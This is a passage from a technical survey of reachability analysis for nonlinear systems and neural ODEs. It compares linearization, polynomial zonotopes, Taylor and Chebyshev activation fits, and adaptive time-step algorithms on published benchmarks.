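The linear term is the stretching of the set, and the quadratic term is the Lagrange remainder that the tool adds. Substituting $v = 1/r$ turns this into the linear equation $v' = -\mu v - M/2$. For $\mu > 0$, $v$ reaches zero, and $r$ therefore becomes infinite, at

$$t = \frac{1}{\mu}\ln\Big(1 + \frac{2\mu}{M r_0}\Big)$$

In the first step of the scalar example, $\mu = 0.57$, $M = 1.54$ and $r_0 = 0.1$. With these values, the model's half-width diverges at about $t = 3.7$. The table compares the model with pure linear growth and with the exact reachable set of $x' = -x + 2\tanh(x)$ from $[0.4,\,0.6]$.

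| Time | Model with remainder | Linear growth only | Exact half-width |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.18 | 0.12 |
| 2 | 0.44 | 0.31 | 0.08 |
| 3 | 1.42 | 0.55 | 0.04 |

The remainder makes little difference at first, but by time 3 it accounts for most of the width. In a real tool, the guess-and-enlarge loop then accepts guesses only for shorter and shorter time steps, so the computation stalls before reaching the final time.

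The exact reachable set, by contrast, first widens slightly and then shrinks towards a point, because every trajectory in it approaches the equilibrium at $x \approx 1.915$. The quadratic term comes from the tool's error bound, so its growth does not measure how far the real states spread.

The model is too pessimistic for this system because it holds $\mu$ at its initial value. A tool recomputes the Jacobian at every step, and once the states pass 0.88 the derivative of $f$ is negative. But some systems keep stretching sets indefinitely, and their trajectories stay in a bounded region only because the flow also folds the set back on itself. The Rössler attractor, a chaotic system with three state variables, does this. Wetzlinger and colleagues found that conservative linearization gave a very loose enclosure for it, even with automatically tuned settings.

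Starting from a smaller set delays divergence, but each halving of $r_0$ adds at most $\ln(2)/\mu$, about 1.2 time units. Halving it to 0.05, for example, moves the time of divergence from 3.7 to 4.8. With ten state variables, halving the starting set in every coordinate produces 1,024 pieces, so the splitting that Althoff and colleagues use to control the linearization error can quickly require a lot of computation when the dynamics expand.

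### Why contracting dynamics are easier

If $\mu$ is negative, the linear term works against the remainder. The half-width stays bounded, and in fact shrinks, as long as

$$r_0 < \frac{2|\mu|}{M}$$

Near the equilibrium of the scalar example, $\mu$ is about −0.83. With $M = 1.54$, the limit is 1.08, far above a half-width of 0.1. A set that starts above the limit diverges in the model even though nearby trajectories converge, because the remainder outweighs the contraction.

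Contraction also shrinks old excess. Over five time units, a small excess shrinks to about 1.5% of its size at a rate of −0.83 but grows about 17-fold at a rate of 0.57. An early error can therefore make the final set far too large in an expanding system, while the excess in a contracting system comes mainly from the most recent errors.

With several state variables, contraction alone doesn't guarantee a tight enclosure. Consider a damped rotation:

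$$x' = -0.5x + y, \qquad y' = -x - 0.5y$$

The true set shrinks like $e^{-t/2}$. If the tool encloses the set in a box after every short step, the rotation makes the boxes grow like $e^{t}$ relative to the true set, so their actual size grows like $e^{t/2}$. A zonotope that keeps its generators shrinks with the flow. Benefiting from the contraction therefore requires a zonotope order high enough that reduction doesn't undo it.

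### When a shorter time step makes the enclosure larger

Kochdumper and Althoff write that a smaller time step improves accuracy and lengthens the computation. Wetzlinger and colleagues show that the first part has a limit. A shorter step reduces the error set that the tool adds at each step, but it also means more steps and more order reductions. They estimate the net effect with a recursion for the size $r_j$ of the set after step $j$:

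$$r_j = (1 + 2\zeta)\,(s\,r_{j-1} + e)$$

Here $s$ is the factor by which the linear dynamics scale the set in one step, $e$ is the size of the added error set, and $\zeta$ limits the enlargement from order reduction to a fraction of the diagonal of the set's bounding box. With $\zeta = 0.0005$, the value used for conservative linearization, reduction can enlarge the set by up to 0.1% per step. That is harmless over 100 steps, but over 10,000 steps it could enlarge the set by a factor of about 22,000.

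The scalar example illustrates the trade-off, although a single state variable would not need order reduction in practice. The next table shows the results of applying the recursion for one time unit, assuming that the remainder keeps its first-step value and every reduction uses its full allowance.

| Time step | Number of steps | Remainder | Estimated half-width at time 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 5 | 0.0305 | 0.219 |
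| 0.1 | 10 | 0.0173 | 0.202 |
| 0.05 | 20 | 0.0118 | 0.197 |
| 0.02 | 50 | 0.0092 | 0.199 |
| 0.01 | 100 | 0.0084 | 0.207 |
| 0.001 | 1,000 | 0.0077 | 0.499 |

Shortening the step to about 0.05 reduces the total excess, because the remainder shrinks by more than the extra reductions add. Below that, the remainder barely changes because the width of the starting set keeps it above 0.0076, so the extra reductions increase the total. Real reductions rarely add as much excess as this calculation allows for, so the best step is probably shorter than it suggests.

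Raising the maximum order makes the best time step smaller, because each reduction then adds less excess size, but it also makes every step slower to compute. A user tuning by hand has to adjust both settings together, along with several others, and the values that work vary widely between systems. For the Van der Pol oscillator, Kochdumper and Althoff used a maximum order of 50, up to 100 dependent factors and a restructuring threshold of 0.01. For a gene network with up to 48 state variables, they used an order of 10, up to 50 factors and a threshold of 1. They report that the time step has the largest influence and that the threshold, which determines how often the tool restructures, can also have a large effect.

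### Letting the algorithm choose

The 2021 algorithm by Wetzlinger and colleagues picks all these values during the computation and revises them at every step. It works for both conservative linearization and conservative polynomialization. It chooses the first time step as follows:

1. Start from an arbitrary trial step and shorten it by 10% at a time. After each cut, compare the widths of the error set before and after.
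2. Stop when a 10% cut reduces the error set by no more than about 15% in at least one coordinate (20% for polynomialization). The error is then close to proportional to the step length, so its size at even shorter steps is easy to predict. Call the current step length $\Delta$.
3. Use the recursion to estimate how large the set would be after time $\Delta$ if the tool got there in steps of length $\Delta$, $0.9\Delta$, $0.81\Delta$ and so on.
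4. Take the step length with the smallest estimate.

In later steps, the algorithm updates $\Delta$ from the previous step and skips most of the search. For a jet engine model with two state variables, the first search gave $\Delta = 0.0226$ and a time step of 0.0071, about a third of $\Delta$.

The estimate is rough, partly because it takes the scaling factor $s$ from the determinant of the matrix exponential, which measures how the volume changes, and applies it to a width. A bad estimate can make the enclosure looser or the computation slower, but it can't make the result unsound, because the tool still computes and checks an error set for whatever step it takes.

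The algorithm sorts the generators by Girard's score and boxes as many as it can while a bound on the resulting enlargement stays below the limit set by $\zeta$, so there is no fixed maximum order. The enlargement is measured by the Hausdorff distance. Because the enlarged set contains the original, this is the greatest distance from any point in the enlarged set to the original set. The algorithm computes the bound by taking the absolute values of each boxed generator's entries, replacing the largest with zero, adding up the resulting vectors and doubling the length of the sum.

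For the three generators boxed in the example above, this gives 0.6, while the actual distance for that part of the set is 0.33. The limit with $\zeta = 0.0005$ would be about 0.006, so the adaptive algorithm would have kept all five generators. It keeps more generators when they point in very different directions, and fewer when many are small or nearly parallel to the axes.

For linearization, the algorithm also chooses between a first-order and a second-order expansion of the dynamics. It computes the error set both ways and uses first order in the next step if the second-order set is less than about 10% narrower in every coordinate. Polynomialization always uses second order because higher orders would produce many more terms that then need reducing.

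Even with a second-order expansion, linearization gives an essentially linear approximation, as Wetzlinger, Kulmburg and colleagues explain in *Adaptive Reachability Algorithms for Nonlinear Systems Using Abstraction Error Analysis* (2022). It computes the quadratic term as a separate set, which loses the link between each state and the value it produced. Polynomialization keeps this link, so the two methods are not equivalent.

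In the 2021 tests, the adaptive settings followed the dynamics closely. One benchmark models an algal bloom with three state variables over 100 seconds. The trajectories run almost straight, turn sharply at about 11 seconds and then run straight again. With linearization, the algorithm took very short steps through the turn and much longer ones afterwards. It used second-order expansions until 13.45 seconds and first-order ones from then on, and the zonotope order never exceeded 20. The comparison below shows the sets that Wetzlinger and colleagues obtained for this benchmark and for a seven-variable model of enzyme activity, alongside results from tools that experts had tuned by hand, including Flow*, which is based on Taylor models.

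| Tool and settings | Algal bloom: time | Algal bloom: final volume | Enzymes: time | Enzymes: final width of one coordinate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive linearization | 7.0 s | 8.0 × 10⁻²¹ | 8.9 s | 0.045 |
| Adaptive polynomialization | 6.5 s | 1.0 × 10⁻¹⁹ | 19 s | 0.025 |
| CORA, tuned by experts | 16 s | 1.2 × 10⁻²¹ | 7.6 s | 0.040 |
| Flow*, tuned by experts | 4.1 s | 8.0 × 10⁻²¹ | 2.3 s | 0.060 |
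| JuliaReach, tuned by experts | 1.5 s | 3.3 × 10⁻²⁰ | 1.5 s | 0.017 |

The adaptive runs were competitive without manual tuning, though not the best in any column. On the enzyme model, adaptive linearization gave 0.045, looser than the 0.040 from CORA with expert settings, although Wetzlinger and colleagues state that both adaptive versions were tighter than every other tool except JuliaReach. On the algal bloom, polynomialization produced a final volume about 12 times that of linearization despite using a more expressive set, possibly because reducing a polynomial zonotope adds more excess than reducing an ordinary one.

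Across a larger collection of textbook systems, the longest time step was typically 10 to 100 times the shortest, so a fixed step would have been far too short or too long for much of each run. Wetzlinger and colleagues measured tightness by comparing the enclosure with the spread of 1,000 simulated trajectories. Polynomialization was generally tighter than linearization, which failed to give tight results for the Van der Pol oscillator and the Rössler attractor. Tuning can find the best time step for a given method, but the remainder may still be too large at that step.

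The 2021 version expanded around the centre of the current set. The 2022 version moves the expansion point half a time step ahead, as Althoff and colleagues did in 2008, and adds two more bounds on the enlargement from order reduction. It also introduces a "gain order", which describes how quickly the error of a set-based method falls as the time step shrinks, much as the convergence order does for an ordinary solver.

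For linear systems, the algorithm in *Fully Automated Verification of Linear Systems*, by Wetzlinger, Kochdumper and colleagues, automatically adjusts its settings to keep the Hausdorff distance between the enclosure and the exact reachable set within a limit the user chooses. The 2021 algorithm for nonlinear systems offers no such guarantee. It minimizes an estimate of the set's size, and the user learns only afterwards whether the enclosure is tight enough to prove the property.

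## Why are networks harder to enclose than textbook equations?

The Van der Pol oscillator, a standard benchmark for reachability tools, is a short polynomial system:

$$x' = y, \qquad y' = (1-x^2)\,y - x$$

When a textbook equation is a cubic polynomial, its derivatives above third order are all zero, so a third-order Taylor expansion reproduces it exactly. A tanh network has nonzero derivatives of every order, so every finite expansion leaves a remainder. Polynomial zonotopes can be curved, but *Chebyshev Polynomial Zonotope Abstractions for Certified Reachability of Learning-Enabled Systems* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026) proves that no polynomial zonotope of any degree exactly matches a piece of the curve $(x, \sigma(x))$, where $\sigma(x) = 1/(1+e^{-x})$ is the sigmoid activation function. A tool must therefore approximate the activation functions, and the error depends on the network's weights,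 width and depth.

### Weights, width and depth

In the two-layer network $W_2\tanh(W_1x+b_1)+b_2$, each second derivative is a sum of one term per hidden unit, and each term contains two weights from $W_1$. Doubling $W_1$ can therefore double the first derivatives, quadruple the second and multiply the third by eight. The set would then have to be half as wide to keep the remainder the same.

A wider network adds more terms to the sum. Some are positive and some negative, so they partly cancel, but a tool that bounds each hidden unit separately cannot account for the cancellation. If 100 terms have random signs and similar sizes, the sum of their absolute values is typically about ten times the size of their sum.

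Depth multiplies weight matrices together. *Second-Order Provable Defenses against Adversarial Attacks* (2020) gives the matrix of second derivatives for output $i$ of a deep network as a sum over its hidden layers:

$$H_i = \sum_{I} B_I^T\,\mathrm{diag}\big(F_{i,I}\odot\sigma''(z_I)\big)\,B_I$$

Here $\sigma$ is any smooth activation function, $z_I$ holds the inputs of the units in layer $I$, and $\odot$ is entrywise multiplication. The matrix $B_I$ holds the first derivatives of $z_I$ with respect to the state, and $F_{i,I}$ holds the first derivatives of the output with respect to the layer's activations. Both contain products of weight matrices, and $B_I$ appears twice.

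The growth can be seen in a chain with one unit per layer, where each layer doubles its input and applies tanh. Two layers then compute $\tanh(2\tanh(2x))$. The bound in the table combines the largest slope and the largest second derivative of every layer, even if they occur at different inputs.

| Layers | Largest slope | Bound on the second derivative | Actual largest second derivative |
|---|---|---|---|
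| 1 | 2 | 3.1 | 3.1 |
| 2 | 4 | 18.5 | 13.3 |
| 3 | 8 | 86 | 54 |

Each extra layer roughly quadruples the actual second derivative, and the bound grows faster still.

Better bounds reduce this loss. *Provable Bounds on the Hessian of Neural Networks* (2024) uses the monotonicity of activation functions to tighten the bounds on second derivatives, and encloses the network with a Taylor expansion and its Lagrange remainder. *Trustworthy AI in numerics* (2025) bounds derivatives of any order recursively, layer by layer, and proves that the bounds stay finite on a bounded region.

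Large weights can also make the flow stretch sets faster. For a network with two activation layers, *Improving the robustness of neural ODEs with minimal weight perturbation* (2025) expresses the difference between two rates of change as

$$f(x)-f(y) = D_2A_2D_1A_1\,(x-y)$$

where $A_1$ and $A_2$ are the weight matrices and $D_1$ and $D_2$ hold slopes of the activation functions. The paper uses this product to bound how fast two trajectories can separate, and looks for the smallest change in the weights that lowers the bound to a chosen value. A lower separation rate should also make the model easier to enclose, because old excess then grows more slowly.

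### What happens at the kink of a ReLU?

The ReLU function, $\max(0,x)$, has slope 0 for negative inputs and slope 1 for positive ones. It has no second derivative at zero, so the Lagrange remainder does not apply to any range that contains zero. Using the remainder formula anyway gives an unsound result. For example, expanding ReLU around 0.1 gives the linear model $x$, which is wrong by 0.1 at the input −0.1. The formula gives an error of zero because the second derivative is zero wherever it exists.

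This may be why Manzanas Lopez and colleagues assume continuously differentiable activation functions inside their neural ODE blocks and allow ReLU only in the ordinary layers. A ReLU neural ODE is still well defined because ReLU is Lipschitz continuous.

A tool can enclose ReLU without derivatives by using a slanted strip. If the input lies between $l<0$ and $u>0$, then

$$\max(0,x) = \frac{u}{u-l}\,x - \frac{ul}{2(u-l)} + e, \qquad |e| \le \frac{-ul}{2(u-l)}$$

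For inputs between $-w$ and $w$, a ReLU unit's error bound is $w/4$. Halving the range halves this bound, whereas it would divide the remainder from linearizing a smooth function by about four. Splitting a set therefore reduces the error more slowly for ReLU units whose input range crosses zero. Other ReLU units are exactly linear over the set and add no error.

Another approach is to follow each linear piece of the network separately. Fixing each hidden unit as active or inactive makes the network affine, so the neural ODE becomes a linear system with a constant input. For one hidden layer, the system's matrix is $W_2\,\mathrm{diag}(c)\,W_1$, where $c_k$ is 1 if unit $k$ is active and 0 if it is inactive. The full model is a hybrid automaton, which is a collection of linear systems (called modes) with rules for switching between them. With $H$ hidden units, there are up to $2^H$ modes.

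Abate, Edwards and Giacobbe (2023), in *Neural Abstractions*, built small ReLU neural ODEs and verified them this way. They aimed to replace a difficult nonlinear system with a neural ODE plus a bounded disturbance that covers the difference. For a jet engine model, they trained a network with 26 hidden units. It has about 67 million possible activation patterns, but only eight occurred in the region of interest. To find those eight, their search adds one unit at a time and discards any combination that no state satisfies.

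The six models Abate and colleagues tested had between 6 and 32 modes and took between 19 and 308 seconds, including training and proving the error bound. On the jet engine, the Taylor-model tool Flow* took 1.3 seconds, compared with 215 for the neural ODE. But on a model whose equations apply one nonlinear function to the output of another, Flow*'s enclosure blew up before the final time, while the neural ODE took 308 seconds to verify. Abate and colleagues report that SpaceEx, the hybrid-system tool they used, has serious difficulty with large numbers of modes. When a reachable set crosses from one mode into another, SpaceEx also has to cut it along the boundary, and a cut zonotope is usually no longer a zonotope.

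Hybrid zonotopes, which add factors restricted to −1 or 1, can represent the graph of a ReLU exactly. *Forward and Backward Reachability Analysis of Closed-loop Recurrent Neural Networks* (2026) uses them for recurrent networks in discrete time. The set's description grows in proportion to the number of ReLUs whose input range contains zero, summed over all time steps, so the paper also offers a looser version that replaces the exact graph with a simpler enclosure.

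### Why a higher Taylor degree can make things worse

Xie and Alanwar show that, for tanh and sigmoid networks, raising the degree of the expansion shrinks the remainder only if the set is narrow enough.

Networks are harder to enclose because the Taylor series of activation functions such as tanh and the sigmoid converge only for a limited range of inputs. A Taylor series converges inside a disc in the complex plane, centred on the expansion point and extending to the function's nearest singularity. Tanh is smooth everywhere on the real line, but it has poles, where it becomes infinite, at $\pm i\pi/2$. Its Taylor series around 0 therefore converges only for inputs smaller than $\pi/2 \approx 1.57$ in size. The sigmoid has poles at $\pm i\pi$, so its limit is $\pi \approx 3.14$. If tanh is expanded around $m$ instead of 0, the inputs can be up to $\sqrt{m^2 + (\pi/2)^2}$ away from $m$. The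 limit is therefore tightest for a unit with inputs centred at zero, where tanh responds most strongly.

The limit applies to a hidden unit's input, which can vary much more than the state does. Suppose a unit sums ten values, each uncertain by 0.1, with weights of 2. Its input can then vary by $10\times2\times0.1=2$ in either direction, which already exceeds the limit. For a tool that expands the whole network at once, depth lowers the limit further. In the chain from the table, the nearest pole is 0.785 from the origin with one layer, 0.333 with two and 0.161 with three.

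A Chebyshev polynomial avoids the limit because it is fitted to a whole interval. Xie and Alanwar use a version that matches the function at $N+1$ points, spaced more closely near the ends of the interval. The error shrinks as the degree increases, as long as some ellipse around the interval excludes the function's poles. If the poles are off the real line, a thin enough ellipse always does.

Their theorem compares the two polynomials for a function whose nearest poles are a complex-conjugate pair at distance $d$ from the centre of the interval:

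- **Taylor.** For a tolerated error $\varepsilon$ and a large degree $N$, the widest interval that the polynomial can cover has a half-width of about $d\,\varepsilon^{1/N}$. This approaches $d$ as the degree grows. On a wider interval, a higher degree eventually makes the error grow exponentially.
- **Chebyshev.** Every half-width $w$ is possible. If the poles lie directly above and below the centre, each extra degree divides the error bound by almost $\rho = d/w + \sqrt{1+d^2/w^2}$. For wide intervals, the required degree grows roughly in proportion to $w/d$.

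Reducing the error of a polynomial approximation to tanh by a factor of a million requires raising the polynomial's degree by about 16 on an interval of half-width 1.57, about 29 at twice that width, and about 56 at four times that width, ignoring constant factors.

Xie and Alanwar illustrate the theorem with the sigmoid on $[-4,4]$, where the half-width exceeds the pole distance of 3.14:

| Degree | Largest Taylor error | Largest Chebyshev error |
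|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.82 | 0.031 |
| 8 | 2.1 | 0.0018 |
| 10 | 3.46 | 0.00044 |
| 32 | 700 | 5.8 × 10⁻¹¹ |
| 64 | 1.6 million | 5.2 × 10⁻¹⁴ |

The sigmoid's Taylor coefficients shrink as the degree rises, but at $x=4$ the powers of $x$ grow faster, so the terms of degree 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9 have sizes 1.00, 1.33, 2.13, 3.45 and 5.60. The degree-10 Taylor polynomial has an error 3.6 times the sigmoid's range on the interval.

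### How much does the Chebyshev fit help in practice?

Xie and Alanwar ran the same polynomial-zonotope algorithm with both kinds of polynomial and measured how large an initial set each could carry to the final time. At degree 4, Chebyshev polynomials allowed these increases in width:

| System | Chebyshev width divided by Taylor width |
|---|---|
| Van der Pol and Duffing oscillators (polynomial) | 1.00 |
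| Adaptive cruise control with a tanh network | 1.05 |
| Oscillator with a sigmoid in its damping term | 1.09–1.16 |
| TORA with a sigmoid or tanh network | 1.25–1.67 |

TORA is a benchmark in which a rotating weight stabilizes an oscillating cart. With the sigmoid controller, the Taylor version failed when the initial set was more than about 76 times as wide as the published one, and the Chebyshev version failed at about 102 times. At the published width, the two enclosures agreed to eight significant digits.

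Making the enclosure 13 to 14% narrower was enough to change some verification results. For one wide starting set of the oscillator with sigmoid damping, the Taylor enclosure blew up after 21 of 100 steps, while the Chebyshev version proved the system was safe.

Chebyshev's gains over Taylor were also modest for classifiers. One test used a tanh network with six hidden layers of 200 units, trained to separate three spiral arms. At a perturbation radius of 0.18, the Taylor version left 58.0% of the input plane unproven, compared with 52.0% for Chebyshev. At a radius of 0.08, the figures were 19.1% and 18.0%. On an MNIST classifier, the Chebyshev version proved for 58 of 60 digits that the label stayed the same under every contrast change of up to 30%. The Taylor version proved this for 52 digits, and interval arithmetic for none.

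These gains are much smaller than those for a single sigmoid, partly because the implementation stores the remainders in an axis-aligned box and re-boxes them at every step, so the wrapping effect limits both versions. The gains also depend on how tight the Taylor version's remainder bounds are. In a first round of experiments the closed-loop ratios were 1.33 to 1.38, but they fell to between 1.09 and 1.22 after Xie and Alanwar tightened those bounds.

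The guarantees for a neural ODE have a further gap, because they apply to a discrete-time map rather than the differential equation. For the continuous systems in the experiments, that map is one step of the Runge–Kutta method, a standard numerical solver. A proof about the differential equation also needs a bound on the solver's error at each step and an enclosure of the states between steps. Xie and Alanwar describe how to add both but leave them out of the experiments.

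None of their benchmarks is a neural ODE. The closest is the oscillator with sigmoid damping, which has a single activation function inside the derivative:

$$x_2' = -x_1 - \big(0.2 + 1.3\,\sigma(x_1/\tau)\big)\,x_2$$

The scalar example $x'=-x+2\tanh(x)$ suggests that a Chebyshev fit would help little when the set is narrow. In the example's second-order step, the Taylor remainder was 0.0011, and a Chebyshev fit over the same range would reduce this to about 0.00016. But the change in the quadratic term during the step added another 0.0089, which the fit would not reduce, so the total error would fall only from 0.0100 to 0.0091. The Chebyshev fit should matter more for neural ODEs with wide starting sets or large weights, where inputs to the hidden units vary by 1.5 or more in either direction.

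### Enclosing a network layer by layer

A tool can avoid differentiating the whole network by enclosing one activation function at a time. Kochdumper, Schilling and colleagues (2022), in *Open- and Closed-Loop Neural Network Verification using Polynomial Zonotopes*, do this for ordinary networks. They start with a polynomial zonotope of inputs and process each unit in a layer as follows:

1. Apply the unit's weights and offset to the set, which is exact.
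2. Compute bounds $l$ and $u$ on the unit's input.
3. Fit a quadratic polynomial to the activation function between $l$ and $u$.
4. Apply the quadratic to the set, keeping the shared factors.
5. Bound the difference between the activation function and the quadratic, and add it as an independent error.

The outputs of all units form the polynomial zonotope for the next layer. Since the quadratic map adds terms, the tool may need to reduce the zonotope's order between layers. For deep networks, it can also switch to linear fits, which do not add dependent generators.

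For tanh and sigmoid, Kochdumper and colleagues usually got better results from a least-squares fit to ten sample points than from a Taylor expansion. Over the interval $[0,1]$, for example, a second-order expansion of tanh around 0.5 has an error of up to 0.022, while a least-squares quadratic fitted to ten evenly spaced points, including both ends, has an error of at most 0.0045. Because the fit alone doesn't bound the error between sample points, the tool then evaluates the difference between the two functions on a fine grid. It uses bounds on their slopes to limit how much the difference can change between grid points, and adds a margin of 0.001.

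ReLU needs no derivative at the kink. If the input range contains zero, the quadratic is

$$g(x) = \frac{u\,(x-l)^2}{(u-l)^2}$$

which starts flat at $l$ and meets the ReLU at $u$. For inputs between −1 and 1 this is $(x+1)^2/4$, and the difference $\max(0,x)-g(x)$ lies between −0.25 and 0. The straight strip needs errors from −0.25 to 0.25, so the quadratic halves the width of the error interval. It works less well when one end of the range is much further from zero than the other. The tool finds the exact error bounds by checking the ends, the kink and the turning points of two quadratics.

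The paper's main application is a system with a neural controller, which reads the state at fixed times and holds its output constant in between. For each control period, the tool encloses the network's output, combines it with the current set of states and propagates both with conservative polynomialization. The state and the control input share their dependent factors, so the enclosure preserves the link between each state and its input.

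The table compares some of the 2022 results with the fastest competing tool that Kochdumper and colleagues list for each benchmark.

| Benchmark | States | Activation | Polynomial zonotopes | Fastest other tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airplane | 12 | ReLU | 7 s | 29 s (JuliaReach) |
| Unicycle | 3 | ReLU | 3 s | 93 s (JuliaReach) |
| TORA | 4 | ReLU | 13 s | 30 s (Sherlock) |
| Cruise control | 6 | tanh | 2 s | 312 s (POLAR) |
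| Cruise control | 6 | ReLU | 2 s | 1 s (JuliaReach) |
| B2 | 2 | tanh | failed | 3 s (POLAR) |

The other tools' times come from other papers, so hardware differences may explain a factor of two but hardly a factor of 30 or more. Kochdumper and colleagues attribute the advantage partly to the independent generators, which keep the error part from growing as fast as the boxes in Taylor models do. The method was also competitive for networks without a control loop. On five problems from ACAS Xu, an aircraft collision-avoidance benchmark with six layers of 50 ReLUs, it took 0.16 to 0.43 seconds.

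### Does this carry over to a network inside the derivative?

In the control experiments, the network's output stays constant during each control period, and the tool encloses it once per period. In a neural ODE, the network sets the state's rate of change at every moment, so enclosing its output at one time isn't enough.

The same layer-by-layer calculation can nevertheless produce what a reachability algorithm needs. Suppose the tool guesses a parallelepiped that contains all states during the next time step and passes it through the network. Each coordinate of the state is a linear function of the parallelepiped's factors, so the dependent part of the output can be rewritten as a polynomial $p(x)$ in the state. The independent part becomes an error set $E$. Within the guessed region, the neural ODE then satisfies

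$$x' = p(x) + e, \qquad e \in E$$

This is a polynomial differential equation with a bounded disturbance, which conservative polynomialization can handle. Abate and colleagues prove soundness for their replacement systems, and the same argument applies here. If the two right-hand sides never differ by more than the disturbance allows, every trajectory of the original system is also a trajectory of the replacement. The tool must still check that the tube stays inside the guessed region.

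This approach would allow ReLU inside the derivative and would need no bounds on the network's second or third derivatives. But the fitting errors would act throughout the time step, and the tool would have to repeat the network enclosure in every round of the guess-and-enlarge loop. Depth would be a problem here too, because a quadratic fit in each layer doubles the polynomial's degree, from 2 with one hidden layer to 4 with two and 8 with three. The tool must then carry this polynomial through the time integration, so a deep network would need linear fits in most layers or frequent order reduction.

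An alternative is Xie and Alanwar's method, which encloses a Runge–Kutta step directly. Each step evaluates the right-hand side four times. A neural ODE with 50 hidden units would therefore require 200 activation-function fits per step, each with its own error term, plus a bound on the solver's error. Neither Xie and Alanwar nor Kochdumper and colleagues report results for a neural ODE, so the gains they measured for controllers and classifiers may not transfer to neural ODEs.

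## Are polynomial zonotopes worth their extra cost?

Tests on textbook systems mostly favour polynomial zonotopes, while a 2022 test on small neural ODEs favoured ordinary ones. The textbook tests used wide starting sets, and the ordinary zonotope runs either failed or had to split their sets. The neural ODE test used small sets, and ordinary zonotopes were nearly as tight as polynomial ones.

### Results on textbook systems

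Kochdumper and Althoff tried sparse polynomial zonotopes on four systems, two of them with ordinary zonotopes for direct comparison:

| System | State variables | Ordinary zonotopes | Sparse polynomial zonotopes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Van der Pol oscillator | 2 | 9.33 s, too loose | 16.52 s, property proved |
| Drivetrain | 11 | 221 s, proved with splitting | 15 s, proved without splitting |
| Spacecraft docking | 4 | 11.8 s, on a different machine | 10.1 s |
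| Gene network | 48 | not run | 122 s |

For the Van der Pol oscillator, the starting set was $x \in [1.23,\,1.57]$ and $y \in [2.34,\,2.46]$, and every run used the same algorithm and settings. The goal was to prove that the trajectories settle into a stable loop. Without splitting, only sparse polynomial zonotopes gave a tight enough enclosure. Quadratic zonotopes, the older polynomial form with a maximum degree of 2, took 13.38 seconds, and their enclosure was too loose. Ordinary zonotopes can succeed on this kind of problem with splitting, as Althoff and colleagues showed for the same oscillator in 2008.

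A short calculation shows why the zonotope run was loose. Around the centre of the starting set, $(1.40,\,2.40)$, the quadratic term in $y'$ is

$$-0.069\,\alpha_1^2 - 0.029\,\alpha_1\alpha_2$$

A polynomial zonotope stores this expression unchanged. An ordinary zonotope needs a new factor for each product, which leaves $y'$ with an uncertainty of ±0.063 unrelated to the starting state. Within 0.1 time units, this can shift $y$ by about 0.006, a tenth of its starting half-width. At its step of 0.005, the algorithm adds such errors more than 1,300 times in one trip around the loop, which takes about 6.7 time units.

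Kochdumper and Althoff also compared the polynomial zonotope at time 3.15 with the exact reachable set, and its outline closely followed the exact set's curved shape. They used a time step of 0.0001 for this comparison, so it shows how tightly polynomial zonotopes can enclose the set, not how tight the 16.52-second run was.

The drivetrain has two rotating masses, and the task was to prove that the engine torque stays at or above 59 Nm from 1.5 seconds onwards. Its dynamics are linear between switches, but the method used for the switches rescales time, which makes the equations nonlinear. Kochdumper and Althoff could prove the property with every set type once they allowed splitting along the longest generator. The zonotope run took 221 seconds and the quadratic zonotope run took 93. The polynomial zonotope run was more than 14 times as fast as the zonotope run because it never had to split.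 If an unsplit zonotope run took about 56% as long as a polynomial one, as it did for the oscillator, roughly 26 complete unsplit runs would fit into the 221 seconds.

The other two examples are little help in choosing between zonotopes and polynomial zonotopes. A change of computer could explain the whole difference between the spacecraft times, and there is no zonotope run of the gene network for comparison. In the adaptive tests by Wetzlinger and colleagues, polynomialization gave the tighter set for the enzyme model but the looser one for the algal bloom.

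### The damped-oscillator test

Manzanas Lopez and colleagues compared ordinary and polynomial zonotopes on neural ODEs trained to model a damped oscillator. Each model has a layer that maps the two inputs to the ODE's state, an ODE block with two hidden layers of 20 units, and an output layer that returns two values. The state has the two original dimensions plus zero, one or two extra ones, which give the trajectories more room. They enclosed the ODE block's states with each type of zonotope, using both fixed and adaptive time steps, and used star sets for the other layers.

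| Added dimensions | Zonotopes, fixed | Polynomial zonotopes, fixed | Zonotopes, adaptive | Polynomial zonotopes, adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 34.0 s | 201.7 s | 574.5 s | 654.0 s |
| 1 | 146.4 s | 1,573.9 s | 4,205.0 s | 3,440.9 s |
| 2 | 441.0 s | over 2 hours | over 2 hours | over 2 hours |

With fixed steps, the polynomial form took 5.9 times as long as ordinary zonotopes in the smallest model, 10.8 times as long with one added dimension, and at least 16 times as long with two. Kochdumper and Althoff's oscillator runs differed by a factor of only 1.8, probably because both used a second-order expansion and so had to bound the same third derivatives, which are also constant for the Van der Pol equations. If the fixed-step zonotopes in the neural ODE test used ordinary linearization, they needed only second derivatives, which are fewer and simpler. The adaptive times fit this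 explanation. Adaptive linearization also computes second-order expansions, and the polynomial form was 14% slower than adaptive linearization in one model and 18% faster in the other.

Adaptive polynomial zonotopes gave the smallest final set in both models that all four methods completed, but the difference is visible only in magnified plots. The full plots span roughly 0.04 in each coordinate and the magnified ones span 0.0001 to 0.0002, so the outlines differ by at most about half a percent of the set's width. Manzanas Lopez and colleagues used fixed-step zonotopes for all their later experiments with nonlinear neural ODEs.

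That was a sensible choice for their models, but the test can't settle the question for neural ODEs in general. It covers one system over 1 second, and the paper doesn't give the starting set, the time step or any volumes. The final output also passes through a layer that the tool handles with star sets, which are convex, so any curvature in a polynomial zonotope would be lost there.

It is also unclear whether the model's ODE block is nonlinear. Manzanas Lopez and colleagues present the test as a comparison of methods for nonlinear neural ODEs, but the extended version of their paper lists the block in the notation it uses elsewhere for layers without an activation function. If that notation is literal, the block is linear, so every method would be almost exact and the near-identical sets would not show how well the methods handle nonlinearity.

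### How much excess is there to remove?

Even if the block is nonlinear, a simple calculation predicts a small gain. In the one-variable model of how excess feeds on itself, with stretching rate $\mu$ and second-derivative bound $M$, the half-width at time $T$ is

$$r(T) = \frac{r_0\,e^{\mu T}}{1-q}, \qquad q = \frac{M r_0}{2}\cdot\frac{e^{\mu T}-1}{\mu}$$

When $\mu$ is zero, the last fraction equals $T$. The numerator $r_0e^{\mu T}$ is the half-width without any linearization error, so $q$ determines the excess. A $q$ of 0.01 makes the set about 1% too wide, a $q$ of 0.5 doubles its width, and at $q = 1$ the enclosure blows up. The table uses $M = 1$:

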